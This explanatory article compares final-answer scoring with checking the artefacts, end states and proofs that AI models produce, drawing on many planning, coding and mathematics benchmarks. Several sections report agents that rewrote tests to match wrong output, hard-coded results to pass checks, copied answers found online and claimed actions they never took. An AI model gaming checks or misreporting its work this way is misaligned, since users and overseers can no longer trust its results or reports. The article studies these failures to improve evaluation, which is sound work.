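# Checking whether an AI model's work runs and meets its constraints, compared with scoring its final answer

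## What answer scoring and artefact checking measure

A benchmark for a language model is a set of tasks with a fixed method for marking the model's responses. The simplest method is final-answer scoring, which stores one short correct result for each task and marks a response right if its result matches. This suits a question like "what is 17 times 23?", where the user needs only the number. It is less suitable for much of what people now ask language models to produce, such as staff rotas, programs and delivery plans. Someone who asks for one of these has to use the whole thing, and can learn little about whether it will work from a single figure such as its total cost.

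Other benchmarks therefore mark the artefact, the object that the model had to produce. A separate program called the checker opens the artefact, tries to run it or follow it, and tests it against the requirements of the task. Many papers call this program a verifier or a grader. A checker takes more effort to build than an answer key. It also misses some kinds of error, one of which a plain answer key catches.

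### The parts of a task

A task that supports artefact checking usually has four parts. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much packaged guidance helps AI agents (language models that act through software tools), requires all four. The instruction describes the goal, the input format, the constraints and the expected output. The environment is where the work happens. In *SkillsBench* it is a container, a sealed-off software installation that starts in the same condition every time and holds the task's data files. The reference solution, which *SkillsBench* calls the oracle, completes the task correctly. The checker is a set of test scripts that return pass or fail, with some tolerance for numbers where the task needs it. A task enters the benchmark only after its reference solution passes every test.

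*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two uses for that rule. A reference solution that passes proves that the task can be solved and verifies that the checker is set up correctly. However, it tests the checker only on good work. A checker that passed everything would also pass the reference solution, and the parts of a task can still conflict in ways that one solution does not reveal.

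Final-answer scoring needs only an instruction and an answer key. To check artefacts, *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 233 agent tasks adapted from 22 earlier benchmarks, formally defines each task as an instruction, a starting workspace, a set of tools, a time limit, a scorer and an artefact contract. The contract is a list of file paths, each paired with a test that returns 1 or 0 on the file's contents. A run meets the contract only if every listed file exists and passes its test.

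### Four parcels and a van

Suppose a firm has parcels of 6, 5, 4 and 3 kg to deliver and a van that carries at most 10 kg. The firm asks five models for the fewest trips and a plan that achieves them. Operations researchers call this kind of problem bin packing. The parcels weigh 18 kg together, so one trip is too few, and the loads {6, 4} and {5, 3} show that two are enough, so the answer key is 2. The models respond as follows.

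| Response | Answer matches key | Executability | Weight limit | Object coverage | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2", with {6, 4}, {5, 3} | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "2", with {6, 5}, {4, 3}: the first load weighs 11 kg | pass | pass | fail | pass | not applied |
| "2", with {6, 4}, {5}: the 3 kg parcel is missing | pass | pass | pass | fail | not applied |
| "2", with {6, 4}, {5, 3}: the second trip starts before the van is back | pass | fail | pass | pass | not applied |
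| "3", with {6}, {5, 4}, {3} | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Final-answer scoring gives full marks to four of the five plans, but three of those four would fail in the yard. The artefact checks catch all three. They also pass the last plan, because it runs, overloads nothing and delivers every parcel. That plan wastes a trip, which is caught only by the answer key or by a separate optimality check that compares the trip count with the known minimum. The optimality check applies only to plans that have passed every other check, since a low trip count is no use if the plan does not work.

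The impossible timetable is not executable. A program is executable if a machine can parse and run it without an error, and a plan is executable if someone can carry out every step in order. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a planning problem as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action, a starting state, and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state under that rule. For the parcels, a state would record the time, the van's position and the parcels still waiting. If the van is due back at 10:00 but the plan has it leave the depot again at 9:30, no permitted step leads from the 9:30 state to the next line of the plan. The plan with the missing parcel is executable, but it ends in a state that is not a goal state.

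A model can produce output that usually runs but is rarely correct. *MARC* (2026), a paper on generating code for objects with moving joints, measures these separately. Its executable rate is the share of objects that load and have a usable motion control. An object can load even if its parts are missing or misplaced, so a second metric measures structure. If a part is missing, the object fails every structural requirement that depends on that part.

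*ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research problems from start to finish, reports a real case like the van in two places. In one run, the agent submitted a schedule in valid format that put the same equipment in different rooms at the same time. The schedule came with a proof of optimality from SCIP, a solver, which is a program that searches for the best solution to a mathematically stated problem. The agent's formulation limited the daily use of each item but omitted the rule against simultaneous use, so SCIP found the best solution to an easier problem. The agent's own validation step also omitted the rule and passed the schedule. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a similar pattern in smaller models, whose solver code may run and produce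 a feasible solution without expressing the intended problem.

A constraint is a stated requirement that is either true or false of an artefact. For example, a load of 11 kg violates the constraint "no load over 10 kg". An artefact that satisfies every hard constraint is feasible, whether or not it is the best possible. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 problems from ten families, including bin packing. The model must return the decisions themselves, without help from a solver. The checker parses the response and looks for structural faults such as unknown items, negative quantities and missing fields. It then evaluates each constraint separately. Next it recomputes the objective, such as the total cost or the number of bins, from the model's decisions instead of using the figure the model reported, and compares the result with an optimum that a solver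 has proved. A plan that violates even one constraint counts as infeasible, with no partial credit.

Whether a broken rule counts as an executability failure or a constraint violation depends partly on the checker's design. A simulator in which an overweight van cannot move would catch the 11 kg load as an impossible action rather than a broken constraint. Including the rule in one of the checks matters more than which check includes it.

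Object coverage is the share of the required objects that are present and handled in the artefact. The plan without the 3 kg parcel covers three of four, or 75%. Coverage needs its own check because leaving objects out makes other requirements easier to meet. An empty plan, for example, overloads no van. In *SCHEDBench*, a benchmark of 1,132 scheduling problems in ordinary language, Sharma and Sharma (2026) measure coverage as the proportion of required assignments that the model produced. They also measure a violation rate, the number of hard-constraint violations per assignment produced, and interpret it only alongside coverage. In the parcel example, the overloaded plan has full coverage and one violation among four assignments, a rate of 0.25. If the checker records the missing parcel under coverage alone, the plan without it has a violation rate of 0 and would look better by that measure.

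### What the answer and the feasibility check each lose

There are seven ways to divide four parcels into two loads. All seven give the answer 2, but only two keep both loads within 10 kg: {6, 4} with {5, 3}, and {6, 3} with {5, 4}. The answer alone therefore cannot distinguish the two good plans from the five bad ones. Let x be a plan, f(x) its number of trips, and F the set of plans that meet every hard requirement. Comparing the answer with the key tests whether the stated number is 2, and the feasibility check tests whether x belongs to F. The task was to find an x in F with the smallest f(x), and neither test alone establishes that x meets both conditions.

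A model can even reach the right number without a plan, by dividing 18 by 10 and rounding up to 2. The same shortcut gives 2 for three parcels of 6 kg each, but no two of those fit in the van together, so the right answer is 3. A model using the shortcut would still score well on a benchmark with few such cases.

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) is a set of 1,000 planning problems in Bangla, for which a model must either produce a plan or declare the problem infeasible. Masud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on correct answers and tested it on 166 problems it had not seen. Its score rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, but on the problems that had a solution, the share of correct plans rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The trained model had mostly learned to reply "infeasible". It gave that reply on 90.9% of the problems, and a program that always gave it would have scored 25.3%.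 The overall score alone would have made the result look like a gain in planning ability.

A feasibility check also loses information, because it does not rank the plans it accepts. Of the 15 ways to group the four parcels into loads, eight respect the weight limit, and the check accepts all eight. One of them is to make four separate trips with one parcel each, even though a business would have to pay for the extra trips. In *ConstraintBench*, the six models tested averaged 85% feasibility on facility location, where the task is to choose which sites to open and which customers each will serve. None of their plans came within 0.1% of the optimal cost, and the median feasible plan missed it by 9.41%. The strict threshold partly explains the lack of successes, but even at a tolerance of 5% the models succeeded on only about 23% of the tasks. Sharma and Sharma found more uneven results for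 GPT-5.5 on plainly worded scheduling problems. Its feasible schedules had a median gap of 4.3% from the best known value and a mean gap of 747.1%, so most were close to the best and a few were very far from it.

The stated answer can also disagree with the artefact. Tso and colleagues compared the objective value each model reported with the value they recomputed from its decisions. The two differed in 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but reported an objective value 2.3 times the true one, so scoring against an answer key would have marked the response wrong.

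One way around the problem is to treat the whole plan as the answer. Masud and colleagues state an order of objectives and a tie-breaking rule in every prompt that needs them, so that exactly one plan is correct and a program can compare it with the key. For the parcels, the rule "send the heaviest possible load first" would leave only {6, 4} followed by {5, 3}. The method is exact and takes little compute, and the strongest model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 98.7%. However, it marks a plan wrong whether the plan breaks a hard constraint or only misses the tie-break. In a sample of 50 wrong plans from the untrained Qwen3.5-2B, 49 broke a hard constraint. GPT-6.1 Sol produced only six wrong plans on the problems that had a solution, and two of those broke a hard constraint. A traveller could have used the other four: one was feasible but slightly too expensive, and three were optimal and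 missed only the tie-break. Six plans are too few to support a rate.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes work that does not meet the task, and a false rejection when it fails work that does. Whether a verdict is an error therefore depends on the task. If the firm only wants to know how many trips to budget for, "2" is correct whatever plan comes with it, and accepting it is not an error. If the firm wants a plan to hand to the driver, the key falsely accepts the overloaded van, the missing parcel and the impossible timetable. A checker that tests only feasibility falsely accepts the three-trip plan, because the task was to use the fewest trips. If the instruction contains no tie-break, a key that stores {6, 4}, {5, 3} as the only right plan would falsely reject {6, 3}, {5, 4}, which also delivers everything in two trips.

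Published benchmarks have both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct work. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, which reports an audit of ten benchmarks, describes a route-planning task in WebArena, a test of agents on websites. The correct duration was 63 minutes, but WebArena accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes". In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, a checker failed agents that had acted correctly because it looked for a page element that the website had since removed. According to the audit, outdated websites caused OSWorld to underestimate performance by 28 percentage points. Liu and colleagues checked for false acceptances in their own results, which came from 9,218 runs and were scored partly by a language model. They removed 143 positive scores that the evidence from the runs did not support, typically scores given for empty outputs or for runs without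 the required files.

Some cases are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. The failing score is a false rejection from the customer's side, though an airline might reasonably call it correct.

### From answer keys to executed work

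Grading work by running it is much older than language models. Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described a grader for student programs in *Automatic graders for programming classes* (1960). According to *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), a blog post about the article, the grader loaded a student's compiled program from punched cards, set up the input, ran the program, compared its output with an expected value and punched an error card if they differed. Traditional benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning in language models relied mainly on answer keys, but execution was a natural test for tasks whose output was code. *Seq2SQL* (2017), on translating questions into the database language SQL, scored each query both by running it and by comparing its text with a stored query. Execution can pass a wrong query that happens to return the right result, which *Text-to-SQL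 in the Wild* (2021) calls a false positive. Text comparison fails a correct query that is worded differently, which the paper calls a false negative. Later coding benchmarks run a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a reported problem in real software and passes the repair only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks no others. For agents, checking has widened from a file to the state of a whole system after the work is done. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database.

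## Choosing what to inspect: the answer, the agent's report, the artefact or the changed system

When an agent is asked to book the cheapest flight for a customer, a benchmark can inspect up to four things. The agent may give a final answer, such as the fare. It writes a report of what it did. It may produce an artefact, such as an itinerary file. It should also have changed the airline's database by adding a reservation. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong, and some take much more work to check.

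| What the benchmark inspects | What its authors must build | What a pass can establish | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A key and a rule for comparing answers | The result is right | Whether sound work or a usable plan lies behind it |
| Agent's report | A person or language model to read it | The agent told the user what it should | Whether the work took place |
| Artefact | A checker that opens or runs it | The object works and meets the tested constraints | Whether the agent put it to use |
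| Changed system | An environment that resets, and a description of the correct end state | The intended change took place | How the agent brought it about |

### When a final answer is enough

Answer keys are popular because test authors can easily collect problems from textbooks and competitions, and a program can quickly mark thousands of responses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, gives both reasons, along with the criticism that models can learn to produce correct answers without solving the problem.

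Scoring the final answer works well when the user needs only the result, there is one correct result that a program can easily recognise, and a model is unlikely to guess it. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. In BANGLAPLAN, by contrast, always giving the same reply was right about a quarter of the time.

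Problem writers can sometimes derive good short-answer questions from a task that has no short answer. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems collected from mathematicians. In one, the model must find a formula for N_g, the number of graphs of a certain kind, for every whole number g from 2 upwards. In the follow-up questions, it must calculate N_3, N_8 and N_10000. A model is unlikely to guess N_10000, and a wrong formula that fits the small cases will probably fail there. However, these numbers can't show whether a formula meets every requirement of the problem, because correct formulas give the same values with or without a long sum. One model submitted a closed formula, meaning one without a long sum, and received full marks from the human grader. Another submitted a formula that required a sum from 1 to g and received two marks out of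 three.

### Reports of work that did not happen

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer who asks a travel agent program to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's special-requests field is still empty, and the customer finds out at check-in. A grader that read only the reply might pass the run.

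ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft built with the data company Toloka, scores the records an agent leaves behind. Each task starts from known records. In one task, these are a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket. The agent can change the records only through the task's tools. A second language model plays the customer and gives the booking reference and their preference only when the agent asks. Every attempt runs in a fresh copy of the environment. The expected end state must differ from the starting state, or an agent that did nothing could pass.

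After the run, a program computes a hash of the database, a short code that changes if the contents change, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. The quiet-room task passes only if the hashes match and the agent's reply tells the customer that the preference is subject to availability. A language model checks the reply, because an agent can phrase the warning in many ways.

The test does not check the order of the agent's tool calls, so an agent can read the support ticket first, or retry a failed lookup, and still pass. The test is much stricter about what the records contain. The expected request is "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", so an agent that recorded the same request in other words would presumably fail unless the booking tool standardised the text.

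The benchmark has 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses, and Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average success rate, 65.36%, and Mistral-Large-3 the lowest, 4.66%. GPT-5.4 passed at least one of its 20 attempts on 91.12% of the tasks, but all 20 on only 25.25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same average, 37.91% and 37.66%, but Opus passed all 20 attempts on 13.81% of the tasks and Kimi on 3.16%. A hotel that wanted an agent to handle bookings unattended would care more about that difference than about the average.

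Microsoft also assigned each failed run to one main category. On average, 77.5% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In 12.1% the agent made the wrong change, and in 7.9% its response was incomplete, contradictory or premature. In the remaining 2.5% it looked things up but never attempted the required change. These shares do not measure how common false reports are, because an agent that hit a tool error and then claimed success would probably fall into the same category as one that admitted the error.

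Dhatri C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*, apply the same principle to software repair. In their benchmark, TraceRoot, an agent reads the logs of a faulty online service and edits the source file that caused the fault. A script then reproduces the incident end to end to test the repair. Three models with reasoning enabled repaired all five incidents, while three without it repaired one each and failed mainly because they never finished. Dhatri C and Yashwanth point out that a scorer based on reports would miss this kind of failure, though one that penalised missing reports would catch at least some of it.

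Five incidents are too few to estimate a success rate, since a model that repairs 80% of such incidents would still repair all five about one time in three. The two groups of models performed very differently on these incidents, but the gap might be different on five others, and the six models may differ in more than reasoning. TraceRoot gives stronger evidence that this kind of check is practical than that any of the models is reliable.

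### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Coding agents often test their work before they submit it, and this seems to help them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that agents that explicitly verified their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and agents may verify more often on tasks they can already do. A grader who relies on an agent's tests can still miss errors, because the same misunderstanding can enter both the work and the test. This is how the impossible equipment schedule in ORAgentBench passed its agent's own validation.

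In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied the problem in finite element analysis. Engineers use this method to calculate how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. In each of the study's 17 tasks, a model has to write a Python function. An evaluator runs the function on fixed inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference implementation.

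Fifteen models first wrote each function five times without being able to run code. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of its trials. Six of the other fourteen models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code. They used two harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools). One, SimpleAgent, accepted a submission only if the agent's latest run of code had ended without an error.

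The agents made 1,020 attempts, 94 of which ended without a submission, mostly because the agents ran out of tokens. The other 926 attempts produced programs that the agents considered finished, but 249 of these (27%) failed the independent evaluation. Hamdi and colleagues examined the logs of all 249 and identified six kinds of failure in the agents' checks, several of which could occur in one submission.

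| Failure in the agent's checks | Cases out of 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a unit cube. The solver failed on a distorted shape. |
| Only general properties tested | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other general properties, as confirmation that its method was correct. |
| Code and reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong reading in both. |
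| Test changed to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output. |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave impossible negative values. |
| Test too lenient to fail | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

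An agent could reduce most of these failures by testing more widely and more strictly. The 71 cases of a shared assumption or error are harder to prevent. If an agent misreads the van's 10 kg limit as 11 kg, it will load 11 kg and test against the same wrong limit, so the load will pass however many tests it runs. The expected values have to come from a source other than the agent's own reading, and even a benchmark's reference model can contain its author's errors.

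The counts are approximate because language models assigned the categories. Three judge models chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the other 145. The study did not examine the checks behind the 677 correct submissions, so it does not show how often agents with narrow tests still get the code right.

Writing good tests is partly a separate skill from writing good code. In another part of the study, models wrote tests that had to accept the reference implementation and reject versions with known faults. Claude Fable 5.1, which was the best at writing the functions, met this standard with 49.9% of its tests, while GPT-6 Astra did so with 82.6%.

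Hamdi and colleagues then gave coding and testing to different models. The tester wrote its tests from the task description, could not read the coder's source code and decided when to submit. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 submissions (93%) were correct. Both models had done worse alone, but they could not run any code then, so some of the gain may come from running and revising the code rather than from having a separate tester. The tester also approved the six submissions that were wrong.

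### Right answers with wrong proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case in which an answer can be right when the work behind it is not, because graders can mark a proof separately from the answer. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. A full solution needs an arrangement of 2,112 tiles and a proof that no arrangement uses fewer. A program could check the arrangement much as it would check the loading plan for the van, but neither the arrangement nor the number proves that 2,112 is the minimum.

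Answer-only marking gives full credit to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. In early 2025, models did well in competitions that mark only the final answer, such as the AIME. But *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, and the best model available before the competition scored just under 5%.

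That result compares scores on different problems, and olympiad problems are harder. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They took problems from final-answer competitions, kept only responses with the right final answer, and asked human judges with olympiad experience whether the proofs were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 scored similarly on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A correct proof accompanied 59.5% of o3's answers.

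Marking proofs is slow and imperfect. Thirteen judges took four weeks to mark the collection of 5,062 proofs, and when two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. The models' own accounts were little help in finding the incorrect proofs. Models stated that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

The research-level problems in IMProofBench allow a similar comparison. Each problem's author marks the proof from 0 to 3, and a program marks the follow-up answers. GPT-5.4 gave complete proofs for 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the answers. The 75% covers only the 45 problems marked both ways, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable. On those 45 problems, the correlation between answer scores and proof marks was 0.51, so answers predicted proof quality only moderately well. Schmitt and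 colleagues also found that the errors were easy to miss. A flawed proof often contained a single false step that the model confidently presented as, for example, a "well-known result".

A model can also write a convincing proof but fail to produce the object it describes. For 50 of the 100 problems in ComBench, the model must write a proof and supply an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, in a fixed format. A language model marks the proof and a program checks the object. GPT-5.5 scored 72.3% on the proofs, and 75.0% of its objects were valid. Its combined score, which lowers a high proof mark if the object fails, was 68.4%. Kimi-K2.6 produced valid objects just as often but scored only 66.3% on the proofs. Some objects may have failed only because the model wrote a sound construction in the wrong format, which the program rejects.

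By May 2026 the strongest model had almost closed the gap between answers and proofs on competition problems. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two answer competitions and 98.2% on the proofs of the 2026 USAMO. Other models were still much better at answers than at proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.3% on answer competitions and 47.0% on the USAMO proofs. Kimi K2.6 scored lower on the answers (72.5%) but higher on the proofs (51.2%). The USAMO has only six problems, too few to rank models reliably.

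Results on research mathematics were more mixed. GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of a set of questions drawn from recent papers. It proved 17.1% of another set in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In a third test, BrokenArXiv, models are told to prove statements that have been altered to make them false. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. For most models, a claim to have proved something was still poor evidence of a proof. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have since appeared, so these figures understate what the best models can now do.

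### How the agent reached the end state

An agent can reach a correct end state in an unacceptable way, and someone has to read the log of the run to find out. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. That was too many logs for people to read, so they used a language model to search for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of the results by hand. Their most detailed analysis covers 1,634 logs from three benchmarks.

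In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answer online instead of doing the research. On two benchmarks for scientific computing, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Kapoor and colleagues also used the logs to find a fault in their own set-up. One agent program for airline tasks came with worked examples taken from the benchmark, so they discarded its results.

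Logs also show differences between failures that receive the same score. An agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks a customer's credit card details and then fails the task. In the airline tasks, some agents paid for flights with the wrong card.

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome scores can hide skipped steps and simulated tool use, in which an agent pretends to have run a tool. They propose that benchmarks add a checklist of required steps, which a language model marks from the full log. One of their tasks asks for the total points scored by drivers older than 28 in a particular Formula One race. GPT-4.1 got the right total but received only 84 out of 100 for its process, because it added up the points without using the code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for its process but got the total wrong.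 The study covers only 20 tasks, so it illustrates that process and outcome scores can differ but doesn't measure how often they do.

The example also shows the main difficulty with checklists, which is that they can mark down correct work because of its method. GPT-4.1's addition was correct, and many users would not mind how it was done. Microsoft ignores the order of tool calls for a similar reason, since a test that requires one sequence of steps rejects other good ones. Checklists are better used for steps that an organisation would insist on even when the result is right, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking.

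Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied checks of this kind to τ-bench, where agents handle airline and retail customers under a written policy. They call a success corrupt if the agent broke the policy or described it wrongly, claimed to have done something it had not, invented data, ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. By that definition, between 27% and 78% of the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 were corrupt. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, though the researchers also read 131 cases. The share would probably be lower if only broken rules counted, because an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does.

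## Checking that a plan can be carried out

A plan lists what a robot, a driver or a program should do, so a checker can test it before anyone acts on it. The checker needs an exact description of when each action is possible and what it changes. Since 1998, researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, have written these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

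A PDDL task has two files. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates them with delivery trucks. The domain file contains the types of object, the facts that can be true of them (such as a truck being in a city) and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, driving a truck from one city to another requires the truck to be in the first city and the two cities to be connected. The effect is that the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. The problem file lists the particular objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

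### Validating a plan step by step

To validate a plan, a program first parses each line into the name of an action and the objects involved. It then tests whether the first action's preconditions are true in the initial state. If they are, it applies the action's effects to get a new state, and tests the next action there. It stops at the first impossible action. If it reaches the end of the plan, it tests whether the goal is true in the final state.

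*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a valid plan. An action aᵢ is possible only if its preconditions are true in state sᵢ, and its effects turn sᵢ into sᵢ₊₁. The plan is valid if every action is possible and the last state is a goal state.

Their example comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot arm rearranges blocks one at a time. A red block stands on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. The arm can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one block from another, or stack one on another. A block is clear if nothing is on it. Suppose a model proposes these three actions.

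| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unstack(red, blue) | Red is on blue, red is clear, the arm is empty | All true. The arm now holds red, and blue is clear. |
| pick-up(blue) | Blue is on the table, blue is clear, the arm is empty | Impossible, because the arm still holds red. Validation stops. |
| stack(blue, red) | The arm holds blue, red is clear | Not tested |

The last action would put the blue block on the red one, as the goal requires. A checker that applied every effect without testing preconditions would therefore find the goal true at the end and wrongly accept the plan. Its computed final state would also have the arm still holding the red block, but the goal sets no condition on the arm. Adding put-down(red) after the first action makes all four steps possible and the plan valid.

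VAL, a program published in 2004, is the usual tool for checking that a plan can be carried out. Huang, Mohan and colleagues use it because comparing a plan with a single stored plan can lead to valid plans being rejected. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in Google's Natural Plan benchmark, where some calendar problems had several valid solutions but only one labelled answer.

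VAL checks a plan against PDDL files, so errors in those files can make its result wrong. In many systems, a language model writes the PDDL and a separate program, called a planner, searches for a plan. If the model omits a precondition, the planner can return an impossible plan, as SCIP did with the equipment schedule. Huang, Mohan and colleagues therefore validate every plan against the benchmark's own PDDL, whoever wrote the PDDL the planner used.

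Parsing can also distort the results. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) tested eight models on PlanBench, a benchmark that presents PDDL problems to language models in plain language or in PDDL, and on two kinds of problem they added to it. Their parser was fairly lenient, accepting "truck0" for an object officially named "t0". Even so, 5,479 of 16,000 attempts gave no output, ran out of time or produced text that the parser could not turn into a plan. Armony and colleagues left these attempts out, so their percentages describe only the remaining 10,521 plans. A model that often fails to produce any plan could therefore look better on these figures than it would to a user.

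### Plans that people approved but a simulator could not run

Before language models could write long formal plans, researchers asked them for household routines in ordinary English. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open". For each of 88 test tasks, they gave each model a worked example of a different task, followed by the name of the test task, such as "Get glass of milk". For each model, ten people judged whether the proposed steps would complete the tasks, and the simulator separately tested whether the steps could run.

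| Source of the plans (size in parameters) | Executable | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117 million) | 18.66% | 15.81% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 39.40% | 29.25% |
| Codex (2.5 billion) | 17.62% | 63.08% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 29.92% | 65.29% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| GPT-3 (13 billion) | 25.87% | 49.44% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 (13 billion), trained on example plans | 66.07% | 64.92% |
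| Codex (12 billion), steps translated | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), steps translated | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Human authors | 100.00% | 70.05% |

People rated the largest GPT-3's plans higher than those written by humans, yet fewer than one in twelve could run in the VirtualHome simulator. Some omitted a step that a reader would fill in without noticing, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Others used words that the simulator did not recognise. A person could follow the instruction "Microwave the chocolate milk", but VirtualHome had no such action, so whether it was wrong to reject the plan depends on who was going to carry it out.

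The larger GPT-2's plans ran about five times as often as the largest GPT-3's, but most of those that ran ignored the task and repeated the worked example. Its plans were also much shorter, at 4.2 steps on average against 9.7, so they had fewer preconditions to violate. For "Go to sleep", its whole plan was "Go to bed". Human judges sometimes accepted plans like this, so even its 29.25% correctness score was probably too high.

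For the "translated" rows, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues replaced each step with the most similar of 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed. GPT-3's executability rose from 7.79% to 73.05%, so much of the problem had been wording. But its correctness fell by almost 12 percentage points, partly because the method did poorly on compound instructions such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste. Someone who measured only executability would have seen a large improvement and not the drop in correctness.

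### The executability rate

In a formal planning problem, a program can also test whether the plan reaches the goal, so human judges are unnecessary. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, argue that the share of valid plans is too strict a measure on its own, because a plan with one flaw scores zero, the same as nonsense. They also report an executability rate, the share of plans in which every action's preconditions are met, whether or not the plan reaches the goal.

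They count only plans of more than three actions, because an empty plan has no preconditions to violate and would otherwise pass. This threshold suits their test but may not suit other benchmarks. It would exclude correct two-action solutions to some of the problems that Armony and colleagues used. It also doesn't exclude longer plans that avoid the task, such as one in which a robot just walks through four rooms.

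Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained a small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on solved problems with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They tested it on problems that needed 17 to 32 actions, and on two kinds of problem it had never seen. These are the results for four of their training methods.

| Training method | Longer plans: valid | Longer plans: executable | New kinds of problem: valid | New kinds of problem: executable |
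|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 34.8% | 42.3% | 0% | 20.1% |
| Examples with the order of the description shuffled | 35.0% | 48.3% | 0% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled examples, with each action's preconditions and effects written out | 29.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Solved examples, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 23.0% |

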